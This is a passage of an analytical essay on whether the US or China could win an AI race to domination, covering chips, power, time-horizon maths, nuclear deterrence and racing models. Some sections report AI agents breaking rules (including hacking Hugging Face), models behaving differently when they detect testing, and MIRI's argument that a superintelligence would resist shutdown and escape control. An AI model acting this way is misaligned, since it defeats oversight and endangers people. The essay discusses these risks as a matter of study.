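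Government testers were less impressed with K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The testers also gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models used about 20 of them to take full control of the target, and K3 used none. These were preliminary tests in a single field, so K3 may have been closer in others. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* notes that its unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers many fields, fell exactly on the trend line set by earlier Chinese models.

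Unreleased models also distort comparisons between countries. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 matches capabilities of advanced U.S. AI models* (2026) notes that the rankings in which K3 did well excluded Anthropic's Mythos. If American companies hold back more of their best work than Chinese companies do, the American lead is larger than public rankings suggest.

The size of the American lead is clearer than whether it is growing or shrinking. The UK institute found that China's lag on cyber tasks had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025, although it was somewhat longer on extended tasks. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. A fair estimate for public models at the end of 2026 is six to nine months, and there is little sign that China has caught up.

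### Chips, electricity and talent

Wang says the United States has about seven times China's compute and that the gap is still widening. Segal puts the American share of the world's AI-cluster performance at about 75% as of May 2025 and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one. Wang's figure is more recent, which may explain part of the difference. The ratio also depends on whether analysts count chips by location or by user. McGuire told Froman that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. A count by location would credit those chips to Thailand rather than China.

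The American sevenfold advantage in chips gives a lead of well under a year because Chinese developers have had to become more efficient and distillation lets them skip part of the work. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic is a competitor, but McGuire provides some independent evidence for the accusation, saying that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes much like it. He also says that distillation replaces only part of the training process, so a developer still needs chips for the rest.

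China's great advantage is electricity. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, and Wang counts 39 nuclear power plants under construction in China and none in the United States. The advantage for AI is smaller than these figures suggest. Much of the new capacity serves homes and factories, and solar and wind farms produce their full output only part of the time. AI also needs much less power than these totals. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course to use 10 to 12 gigawatts by the end of 2026. American developers struggle to get enough power to a particular site quickly, while Chinese developers can get the power but not the chips to use it.

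Spare electricity could still help China make up for worse chips. McGuire argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that total computing power is what counts, and that a country can, up to a point, get it by combining many inferior chips. Inferior chips use more electricity for the same work, which matters less in China. But China would first have to manufacture enough of them. Wang also expects that Chinese chips will take at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

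The American lead in talent is less clear. China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, according to Segal, and Stanford credits it with 41% of top AI papers. However, many of those researchers move to the United States. Wang says they come for the chips as well as higher salaries, so China's shortage of compute also drives away some of its best people. China is catching up in the number of notable models it produces. In 2024 the United States produced 40 and China 15, and the figures in Stanford's 2026 report are 50 and 30.

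### Whether either state is racing to superintelligence

A state that is behind in AI is not necessarily trying to reach AGI first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define a state as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state would avoid anything that slowed its own developers and try to slow its rivals. They argued that, by this standard, no race between states was yet under way.

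Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has made the fullest case that China is not racing to build AGI. He thinks the real race is between American companies. In The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was near and that its leaders had not made AGI a national goal. The leaders wanted AI to raise productivity and move the economy away from cheap exports. The government was also drafting AI laws and calling for international cooperation on safety. In his view, American companies used the threat of Chinese AGI to ask for public support and lighter rules. In later work quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

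There is good evidence that the story of a race with China has been useful to those who tell it. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would give China the lead. Transformer, which reports both cases, draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his view. The story could also be true even though it helps American lobbyists, and the actions of Chinese companies and officials are better evidence of whether it is.

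Chinese companies do want AGI. DeepSeek and Alibaba have said so, as has Zhipu's chief executive. Official policy has also changed since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits the government to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean AI with many uses. AI+, the government's main programme for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which suggests that it sees AI as a technology to spread widely rather than a weapon to acquire first.

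Beijing's chip policy also fits poorly with a race. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and Wang lists its restrictions on Nvidia's products among the difficulties Chinese developers face. In 2025 the government summoned Nvidia over an alleged hidden capability in its chips, which the company denied (UTS 2025). A state that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would let its developers use the best chips they could get. It would also hesitate to let them publish their best models for rivals to download, although companies that are behind have commercial reasons to publish.

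The weakness in Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is that China may be holding back because it lacks chips rather than ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, China's restraint could end once the shortage is over. On present evidence, Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, while the state is pursuing AI adoption and self-sufficiency and keeping AGI open as an option.

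The American record is also mixed. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan-style AGI programme, which would have put the state itself in the race, but the commission can only advise Congress. The Trump administration named its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then Trump's lead official on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology.

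American chip policy has followed that second idea of winning. In 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to comply with earlier controls. National security experts objected, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts. The government later allowed sales of the stronger H200, with conditions. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to do without them. That may be sound trade policy, but a government determined to reach AGI first would not sell its only serious rival the input that rival most lacks. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

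McGuire would tighten the controls instead. He told Froman that China was becoming more reliant on American technology, since K3 needs advanced chips to run as well as to train, and American firms make almost all of the suitable ones. He argued that cutting China off would widen the American lead and give Washington time to write safety rules without fear of being overtaken. His argument assumes that Washington would use the time that way. It also conflicts with Sacks's prediction, because a complete cut-off would give China the strongest possible reason to build its own chips. Which argument is stronger depends largely on how long China would take to build them. If Wang's estimate of a decade or more is right, McGuire's is stronger for any race that ends sooner.

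### Why no other state is a contender now

By Segal's figures, the United States and China together had about 90% of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025. All other countries combined had roughly a tenth, which is about the share of the world's AI compute that OpenAI alone was probably using at the end of the year. Europe produced three notable models in 2024. No state besides the United States and China has a company that can spend tens of billions of dollars a year to keep up, and a government that wanted to start one would have to find the money, chips and researchers all at once.

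Each of the stronger outsiders has some of what it needs to compete. Britain has many skilled researchers and, in its AI Security Institute, some of the world's best testers of frontier models, but its most important laboratory belongs to Google. France has Mistral and plentiful nuclear power, but Mistral is far too small to compete with the leaders. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy, and both are spending heavily to develop their own AI industries, according to the Middle East Institute. But they still have to buy advanced chips from American companies, so Washington can limit their progress.

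India trains many engineers, but it has little compute, and many of its most ambitious researchers work for American companies. Japan and South Korea contribute to the chip supply chain in ways the leaders can't easily replace, but neither has a frontier model. Russia is the weakest developer of these countries. Western sanctions limit its access to advanced chips, and many of its technology workers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Its intelligence services might still be able to steal AI technology from other countries.

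Segal doubts that any middle power can catch up if progress continues to require enormous amounts of money, energy and compute. He adds that the leaders' advantage could become permanent if AI also starts to improve itself. A country that hopes to enter the race later is therefore betting that frontier AI will become much cheaper to build.

### What could change the list

Nationalisation would change the strength of the competitors more than their number. China's compute is spread across at least five serious developers and many other users. In May 2025, its total share of the world's AI compute was probably a little larger than the share OpenAI had at the end of that year. A government that pooled it all could have given one project as much computing power as any American company had. Pooling would be difficult in practice because the chips vary in quality, sit in many places and are used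 by other businesses. Washington could also respond by pooling a much larger stock. Even so, a Chinese state project would be a more serious competitor than any Chinese company is today, and a move to centralise compute would be the clearest warning that one had begun.

If the American government took over an AI company, it would control AGI directly, which would affect the balance of power inside the country as well as abroad. The takeover might also slow the work if researchers left or the company lost its commercial revenue. Britain could in principle seize DeepMind's offices but would gain very little, because Google could keep the models and most of the chips out of reach.

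A state could reach the frontier overnight by stealing a model. It would probably fall behind again, because it would lack the ability to build the next model and the original developer would have a better one within months. Theft of an AGI would be far more serious because the stolen system could itself carry out the research. Even then, the state would need a great many chips to run the system at scale, which favours China over Russia.

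A breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking would do more lasting damage to the American lead. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, because it would have almost every other advantage if it could solve its shortage of compute. He has since become more doubtful, partly because China's economy is weak and its entrepreneurs live in fear, but he still sees chips as the main constraint. A training method that needed far less compute would damage the American lead in a similar way, and could also help middle powers.

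A crisis over Taiwan could close the gap by slowing the United States. American companies design their AI chips at home but have most of them made in Taiwan, while China now makes its AI chips on the mainland, as McGuire explains in ChinaTalk. In a blockade, the United States would still have its existing chips, and so a large lead at first, but it would lose most of its new supply while Chinese factories kept working. The lead would shrink as the blockade went on. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to end in war.

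## The view that the first to succeed could dominate everyone else

The United States leads China in AI by roughly six to nine months. Some people think even a lead this short could let the leader dominate everyone else. They expect AI to take over the work of improving AI, so that a small lead grows and the leader can turn it into military and economic power that no rival can resist.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end of this process a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for complete world domination. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, credits two 2024 essays with spreading the idea that the United States should race to get such an advantage. The essays are *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Mateusz separates four claims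 that advocates of racing tend to treat as one: AI could in principle confer such an advantage, the United States could get it soon, American dominance would be good, and racing would be worthwhile even after rivals responded.

One can accept the first claim and reject the last. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that the only country with superintelligence might overpower the others as thoroughly as Spanish conquerors overpowered the Aztecs. They still oppose any attempt to become that country, because they expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) has a more modest goal, an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic is a contender itself and would benefit commercially from the limits it recommends on Chinese developers.

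### AI that does AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that matches the best human researchers and works 100 times as fast. Ten thousand copies of it would do the work of a million people. They argue that even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival that automated its own research six months later would start about five years behind, measured at today's pace.

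The best outside evidence that this has begun is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator to which Anthropic gave unusual access. The assessment suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

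An intelligence explosion requires more than a doubling. The feedback loop in which better models help produce still better ones must be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the developer gets no more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the METR assessment shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed and the third a little stronger. He is less sure about the second.

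Davidson doubts that there will be enough compute. AI researchers may think of far more experiments than the available chips can run, in which case adding more researchers would achieve little. He points out that progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in compute, which rules out the strictest version of this objection. A shortage could still limit progress later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

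Believers in dominance reply that AI could design better chips, as Amadori and colleagues explain. Better designs would help, but factories would still have to make the chips. A better reply is that a compute bottleneck would hurt followers more than the leader. Anthropic argues that a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find more efficient methods, and that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". It cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The bottleneck objection therefore weakens the case for an explosion but strengthens the case for a slower but lasting American lead.

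AI also has to learn which research is worth doing. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR now rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago.

Automated research would first leave outsiders with less time to respond. Suppose a country needs two years to approve and build a large data centre. If AI progress became ten times faster, the equivalent of 20 years of progress at the old pace would take place before the data centre opened. The country might not even know that progress had sped up, since the developer could treat the evidence as a trade secret.

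### How a small lead could grow

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's earlier estimate of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of a previous update, describes the change as a rise in annual growth from about threefold before 2024 to about tenfold.

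If a follower repeats the leader's progress L months later, and horizons double every T months, then the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of

**R = 2^(L/T)**

The table shows this factor for three lags. The last row is a hypothetical case in which progress becomes twice as fast again.

| Doubling time | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
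| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1.8 months | 3.2 | 10 | 102 |

A developer with a six-month lead could once do tasks 1.8 times as long as its follower could, and can now do tasks 3.2 times as long. The gap in hours grows even when the doubling time is constant. METR found that the best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours. A follower six months behind would manage about 8.5 hours, a difference of 18.5. After another year at the same pace, the leader would reach about 272 hours and the follower 86, a difference of 186.

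These sums hold only if the follower speeds up as much as the leader does. If the leader's own AI causes the acceleration and the leader keeps it secret, the follower may not speed up as much, and a small lead could grow into a lasting one. Suppose the leader's horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the follower's every seven. A follower that starts six months behind will be almost 12 months behind a year later, and the leader's horizon will be nearly ten times as long.

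It does not seem to have happened between the United States and China. China's lag has stayed at roughly half a year while METR's doubling time has almost halved, so Chinese developers must have sped up as well. Anthropic thinks they did so partly through distillation and access to restricted American chips. It cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asian data centres, on American chips that they cannot legally buy for use in China. If Washington closed these routes, Anthropic says, models that American companies released in 2028 might have no Chinese equal until 2029 or 2030. With a lead that long, at the current doubling time, American models would be able to complete tasks 10 to 100 times as long as Chinese models could.

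Theft could quickly erase the lead. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2024 that security at American companies was so poor that China could steal their methods. He also feared that China might steal an automated AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion and overtake the United States by being less careful. Advocates of a lead answer that companies must protect their secrets much better. That will be difficult, because even one disloyal employee could give a rival useful information. A few paragraphs in a safety report might be enough to help a rival. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

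An older prediction is also a reason for caution. In a presentation to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic said that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". At the end of 2026, several companies are still within a few months of each other. The prediction was about later generations of models, so it may still prove right.

If leads did start to grow, outsiders would have fewer places to buy AI. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, American AI supports the world economy, and Chinese companies compete only for the business of a few autocracies. Most countries would then depend on American suppliers. They could no longer wait a few months for a cheap copy, because even a recent copy would be far inferior.

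### Why a gap in task length is not a gap in power

An AI that can do tasks 3.2 times as long does not make its owner 3.2 times as powerful, partly because the same proportional increase in task length does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than those that take two minutes. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

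Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, nobody can say how much better one model is than another.

The doubling time estimate seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Within that margin, a six-month lag still means a 2.9- to 3.6-fold difference in time horizon. But the horizons could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so the hours in the example above are much less certain than the ratios.

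METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the forecasts implied that the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. OpenAI's data suggested about 12 minutes, and Google's about nine. The comparison is rough, because the forecast figure comes from benchmarks other than METR's and Anthropic's models may do better, but the gap is more than a hundredfold. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

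A government's power depends on much more than how difficult a task its AI can do. The government also needs enough chips to run many copies of its AI, people who trust the results, and factories and armed forces that can use them. A government whose AI is less capable can make up some of the difference by dividing long tasks into shorter ones and having people check each stage.

A small gap in ability occasionally has a large effect. In the test of browser flaws described earlier, the best American models could often take full control of the target and Kimi K3 never could, although the models were probably less than a year apart. The dominance view is most plausible for abilities like this, where a task is impossible up to a certain level of skill and then suddenly becomes easy.

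### From a lead in AI to military dominance

Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to prepare its defences, but an American-led coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because billions of automated scientists would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

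Aschenbrenner describes military technology advancing by a century in a decade, ten times the normal pace. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 to 30 years of technology, as in the Gulf War, but a lead of six months would amount to only five. For six months to amount to 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. The present American lead could then be decisive, but only if military technology accelerated far more than the tenfold he describes.

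Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with the lesser one could overpower most opponents, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly disables an entire country's infrastructure, but it would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with the greater one, which they call a "strategic monopoly", could prevent retaliation too. AI might, for example, find submarines now hidden in the ocean, locate mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably give its owner this greater advantage, including the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they were used. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress.

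The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A state could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all of an opponent's weapons before the opponent could use them, or by stopping every weapon on its way. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either reliable. An attacker would need to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at the same moment, in an operation it could never rehearse under real conditions.

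If an attacker must destroy 100 nuclear weapons and has an independent 99% chance with each, it will destroy them all only 37% of the time. With a 99.9% chance for each, it succeeds about 90% of the time, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation. But the chances may not be independent, because a single cyberattack on the opponent's command system might disable everything at once. Such an attack is probably the best hope of defeating deterrence with AI.

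Fearon answers that nuclear states can isolate their command systems from outside networks and adapt in many other ways, even without AGI. They can build decoys, choose routes at random, or hide submarines in large lakes. If missile defences became nearly perfect, they could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. A state may need few resources to deter a much stronger one. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous.

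It is hard to say what would defeat all of these countermeasures, short of an AI that could control the minds of the people in charge. Fearon admits that he has no answer to such an AI, but he complains that there is no point in discussing policy if people can credit superintelligence with any power they like. He reasonably asks advocates of dominance to explain how AI would solve particular problems. His argument is weaker on timing, because a state without AGI would have to devise, fund and build its countermeasures at human speed. But a nuclear state can deter an attack without being confident that its weapons would survive, because an attacker would need to be confident of destroying them.

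Deterrence could also fail if leaders merely believed that AI was about to make it ineffective. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that this belief could be enough to make a state attack first. The resulting war could harm outsiders even if no state would ever have gained the advantage that leaders feared.

Fearon's reassurance applies to states with nuclear weapons, which most outsiders lack. He accepts that AI could help an army take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces. He guesses that AI would generally favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground, but this would be little help to a defender without comparable AI. A winner might therefore be able to dominate Brazil or Indonesia but not China. The lesser of the two advantages that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could be enough to dominate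 outsiders without a nuclear ally.

### The time needed to build weapons and wealth

A country with a brilliant design for a drone swarm still has to build the factories, train the troops and settle thousands of small decisions on which people disagree. Fearon thinks these delays will usually give rivals time to respond, and that the greatest military benefit may go to whichever country reorganises its arms industry best.

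Software is the exception, because nobody has to manufacture it. Anthropic expects that a government could, within weeks, deploy a new AI ability to find security flaws or coordinate drones. Recent experience supports the claim about speed, but not the one about dominance. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic probably had the best AI model for hacking in the world, and the most visible result was that some widely used software became safer. A government might use a much more capable model very differently.

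Economic dominance requires the leader to stay ahead for many years, whereas a cyberattack might take a few days. Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach tens of percent a year and that the leader's economy would dwarf the others within a decade. If the leader grows at 30% a year and everyone else at 3%, its economy grows by 26% relative to theirs in one year and about tenfold in ten years. But if the others get the same technology after one year and then grow just as fast, the leader keeps only the 26% gain, which is valuable but far from dominance.

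Even enormous superiority does not always let a country impose its will. Mateusz points to American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and to North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have driven off outsiders with Stone Age weapons. India could conquer the island, so the example shows restraint as much as a limit on power. A winner with fewer scruples might succeed where the United States failed. But it would have to want control very badly, and advocates of racing seldom explain why it would.

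### What the winner would do with its lead

The essayist Gwern asks in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* what a country would do with its lead. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year before China and shows it to the world. China now knows that AGI is possible, has some idea of how to build it, and has strong reasons to hurry. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, or share the technology to placate China. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern doubts that any government would take the drastic options, and without them the lead runs out. Asking the AGI for a plan may not help, because its best plan might be one the government has already refused to carry out.

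Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on developing the technology and rules for its safety. He expects China to agree because it would know it was going to lose. He compares the arrangement to nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries gave up the bomb in exchange for help with nuclear power.

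The deal has three weaknesses. China would have to believe that it had lost while it could still act, which is when it would be most tempted to attack. If Fearon is right, China could also refuse the offer and rely on its nuclear weapons. And a country that expects to become unbeatable can't easily make a believable promise to leave others alone, since nobody could punish it for breaking it.

Aschenbrenner also thinks the deal needs a lead of about two years, partly so that the winner can slow down and make its AI safe. He sees no margin for safety in a two-month lead. The present lead is much closer to two months than to two years. Anthropic's proposals are meant to lengthen it, but for a different purpose. The company wants the United States to use its lead to set rules and persuade China to cooperate. It says that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line, and it expects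 an "ongoing contest for advantage". This approach partly avoids Gwern's question because it doesn't require a final victory, but it does require the United States to stay ahead indefinitely.

Countries outside the contest would have little say in either plan. Aschenbrenner's deal is between the winner and its strongest rivals, and a ban on developing superintelligence would apply to everyone else too. An outsider might welcome the ban and a share in the benefits, but both would depend on the winner's goodwill, and Washington and Beijing may not be equally trustworthy.

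### What would have to happen for the view to be right

The view needs a series of things to be true, and some of them should be visible in advance.

| What must be true | What would show it | Evidence at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds itself up | Progress keeps accelerating without faster growth in compute, and AI designs good experiments unaided | Roughly a doubling at one company; experiments still weak |
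| A small lead grows | Followers fall further behind in months over several generations of models | China's lag roughly steady; no company ahead for long |
| The lead produces usable weapons | New weapons go from idea to mass use before rivals can respond | Possible for hacking; no sign of it where factories are needed |
| Nuclear deterrence fails | Nuclear states can no longer hide or protect their weapons, even after adapting | No public sign |
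| The winner acts in time | A government has a plan to stop its rivals and is willing to carry it out | Proposals for a deal, but no official plan |

The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the last three. If each of the five had a 70% chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 17%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why someone can take every part of the argument seriously and still think world domination is unlikely.

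The fourth claim does not apply to a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, because the winner would not need to defeat deterrence to dominate it. With the same invented numbers, such a country's chance of being dominated rises to 24%. It may also have less time than China, because a winner could gain power over a weak country long before it could challenge a strong one.

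## The view that no winner would keep control

World domination through AI would require an AI that does what its owner wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think nobody is on course to build one. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would escape its makers' control and kill everyone, whichever company or country made it. In a briefing, MIRI (2024) calls superintelligence "not a national weapon" but "a global suicide bomb".

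If they are right, the winner would have almost no chance of keeping control, so it would hardly matter to outsiders who wins. An outsider who believed this would try to stop the race rather than back a side. *Resources for Chapter 13*, an online supplement to the book, calls a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward".

### Why the builders might lose control

MIRI's *The Problem* starts from the claim that AI will not stop at human ability. Within a year, AI went from never beating a professional at the board game Go to never losing to one. MIRI expects the same in science and strategy.

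An AI that can complete long projects must keep pursuing a goal when something gets in its way. The chess program Stockfish has no human-like desires, but it switches to another plan when an opponent blocks the first. This persistence would make a more general AI useful, but people who tried to shut it down or retrain it would be obstacles too. The AI could be dangerous without hating anyone, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no interruptions.

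That would be fine if developers could choose the AI's goal, but MIRI thinks they can't. Training adjusts a huge network until its outputs look right, and many different goals could produce the same outputs. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured people who had more descendants but left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste helped until people invented junk food. Developers normally correct such mistakes by trial and error, but a serious mistake with a superintelligence could leave them no chance to try again. MIRI's leaders think the chance of human extinction is more than 90% unless governments act soon.

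The comparison with evolution is limited because developers, unlike evolution, can test a model, change its training data and try again. MIRI replies that this works only while the model is too weak to resist correction or hide its faults. Nobody can settle the dispute by experiment until someone builds a much more capable system, so the 90% figure is a judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most cited scientists, has suggested both a 10% risk within 20 years and a risk of more than 50%.

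Rendall and colleagues make a more cautious case. They describe three risks for a state that races to superintelligence: a rival could overtake it, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI, in which case "AI itself wins the race". Only the first risk is mainly a problem for the competitors. The paper treats loss of control as possible but not certain, and cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

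### What happened in 2026

There is now some direct evidence that advanced AI does not reliably stay within its rules. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents broke their rules. In one, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another happened while the UK AI Security Institute was testing an Anthropic model. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the best models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour when they do.

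These incidents fall well short of proving MIRI's case. None of the systems was superintelligent, and people discovered and investigated what the systems had done. The British test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off, as Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Breaking a rule to finish a task is also different from pursuing power over many years.

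Still, the incidents involved models from both of the leading companies, so it is hard to blame a single careless developer, although companies' models differ in how often they break rules. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The evidence supports the claim that developers have not solved the problem, but does not show that they can't.

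### How racing could raise the risk

Racing leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubled the pace of development, each generation of models would be the best available for only half as long. Researchers would then have half as much time to study it before a more dangerous one replaced it.

Racing also makes it harder to stop. The same paper uses a picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which one line shows how capable a developer's AI is and another shows the highest capability the developer could handle safely. If the first line is about to cross the second, the developer has to pause. Much safety research measures how close the lines are, which is of little use to a developer who feels unable to pause.

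The least careful competitor may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41%. Secrecy increases the risk, because developers that hide their methods can't easily check each other's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Several developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but there is little evidence of how well these work in the long run.

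Governments might even accept the danger knowingly. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. A country outside the race has much less reason to take that gamble, because it would be risking everything only to decide which foreign power came first.

### A model of teams that cut corners

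Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race in which each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so:

**score = capability − safety**

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The danger then depends only on how careful that team was:

**chance of disaster = 1 − the winner's safety**

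Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8, its rival has 0.5, and both know this. If the rival takes no safety precautions, it scores 0.5. To stay level, the leader can have a safety level of at most 0.3, the size of its lead. The more capable team wins, but with a 0.7 chance of disaster.

Whether the rival would spend nothing depends on how much it minds losing. This is the model's enmity parameter, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The figure of 0.3 is for an enmity of 1.

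If enmity is 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6. To catch up, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, for a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60% chance of a success worth half as much to it. Both options have an expected value of 0.3 for the rival, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety.

The table shows the average risk, calculated from the model's formulas, when each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

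| Enmity | What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
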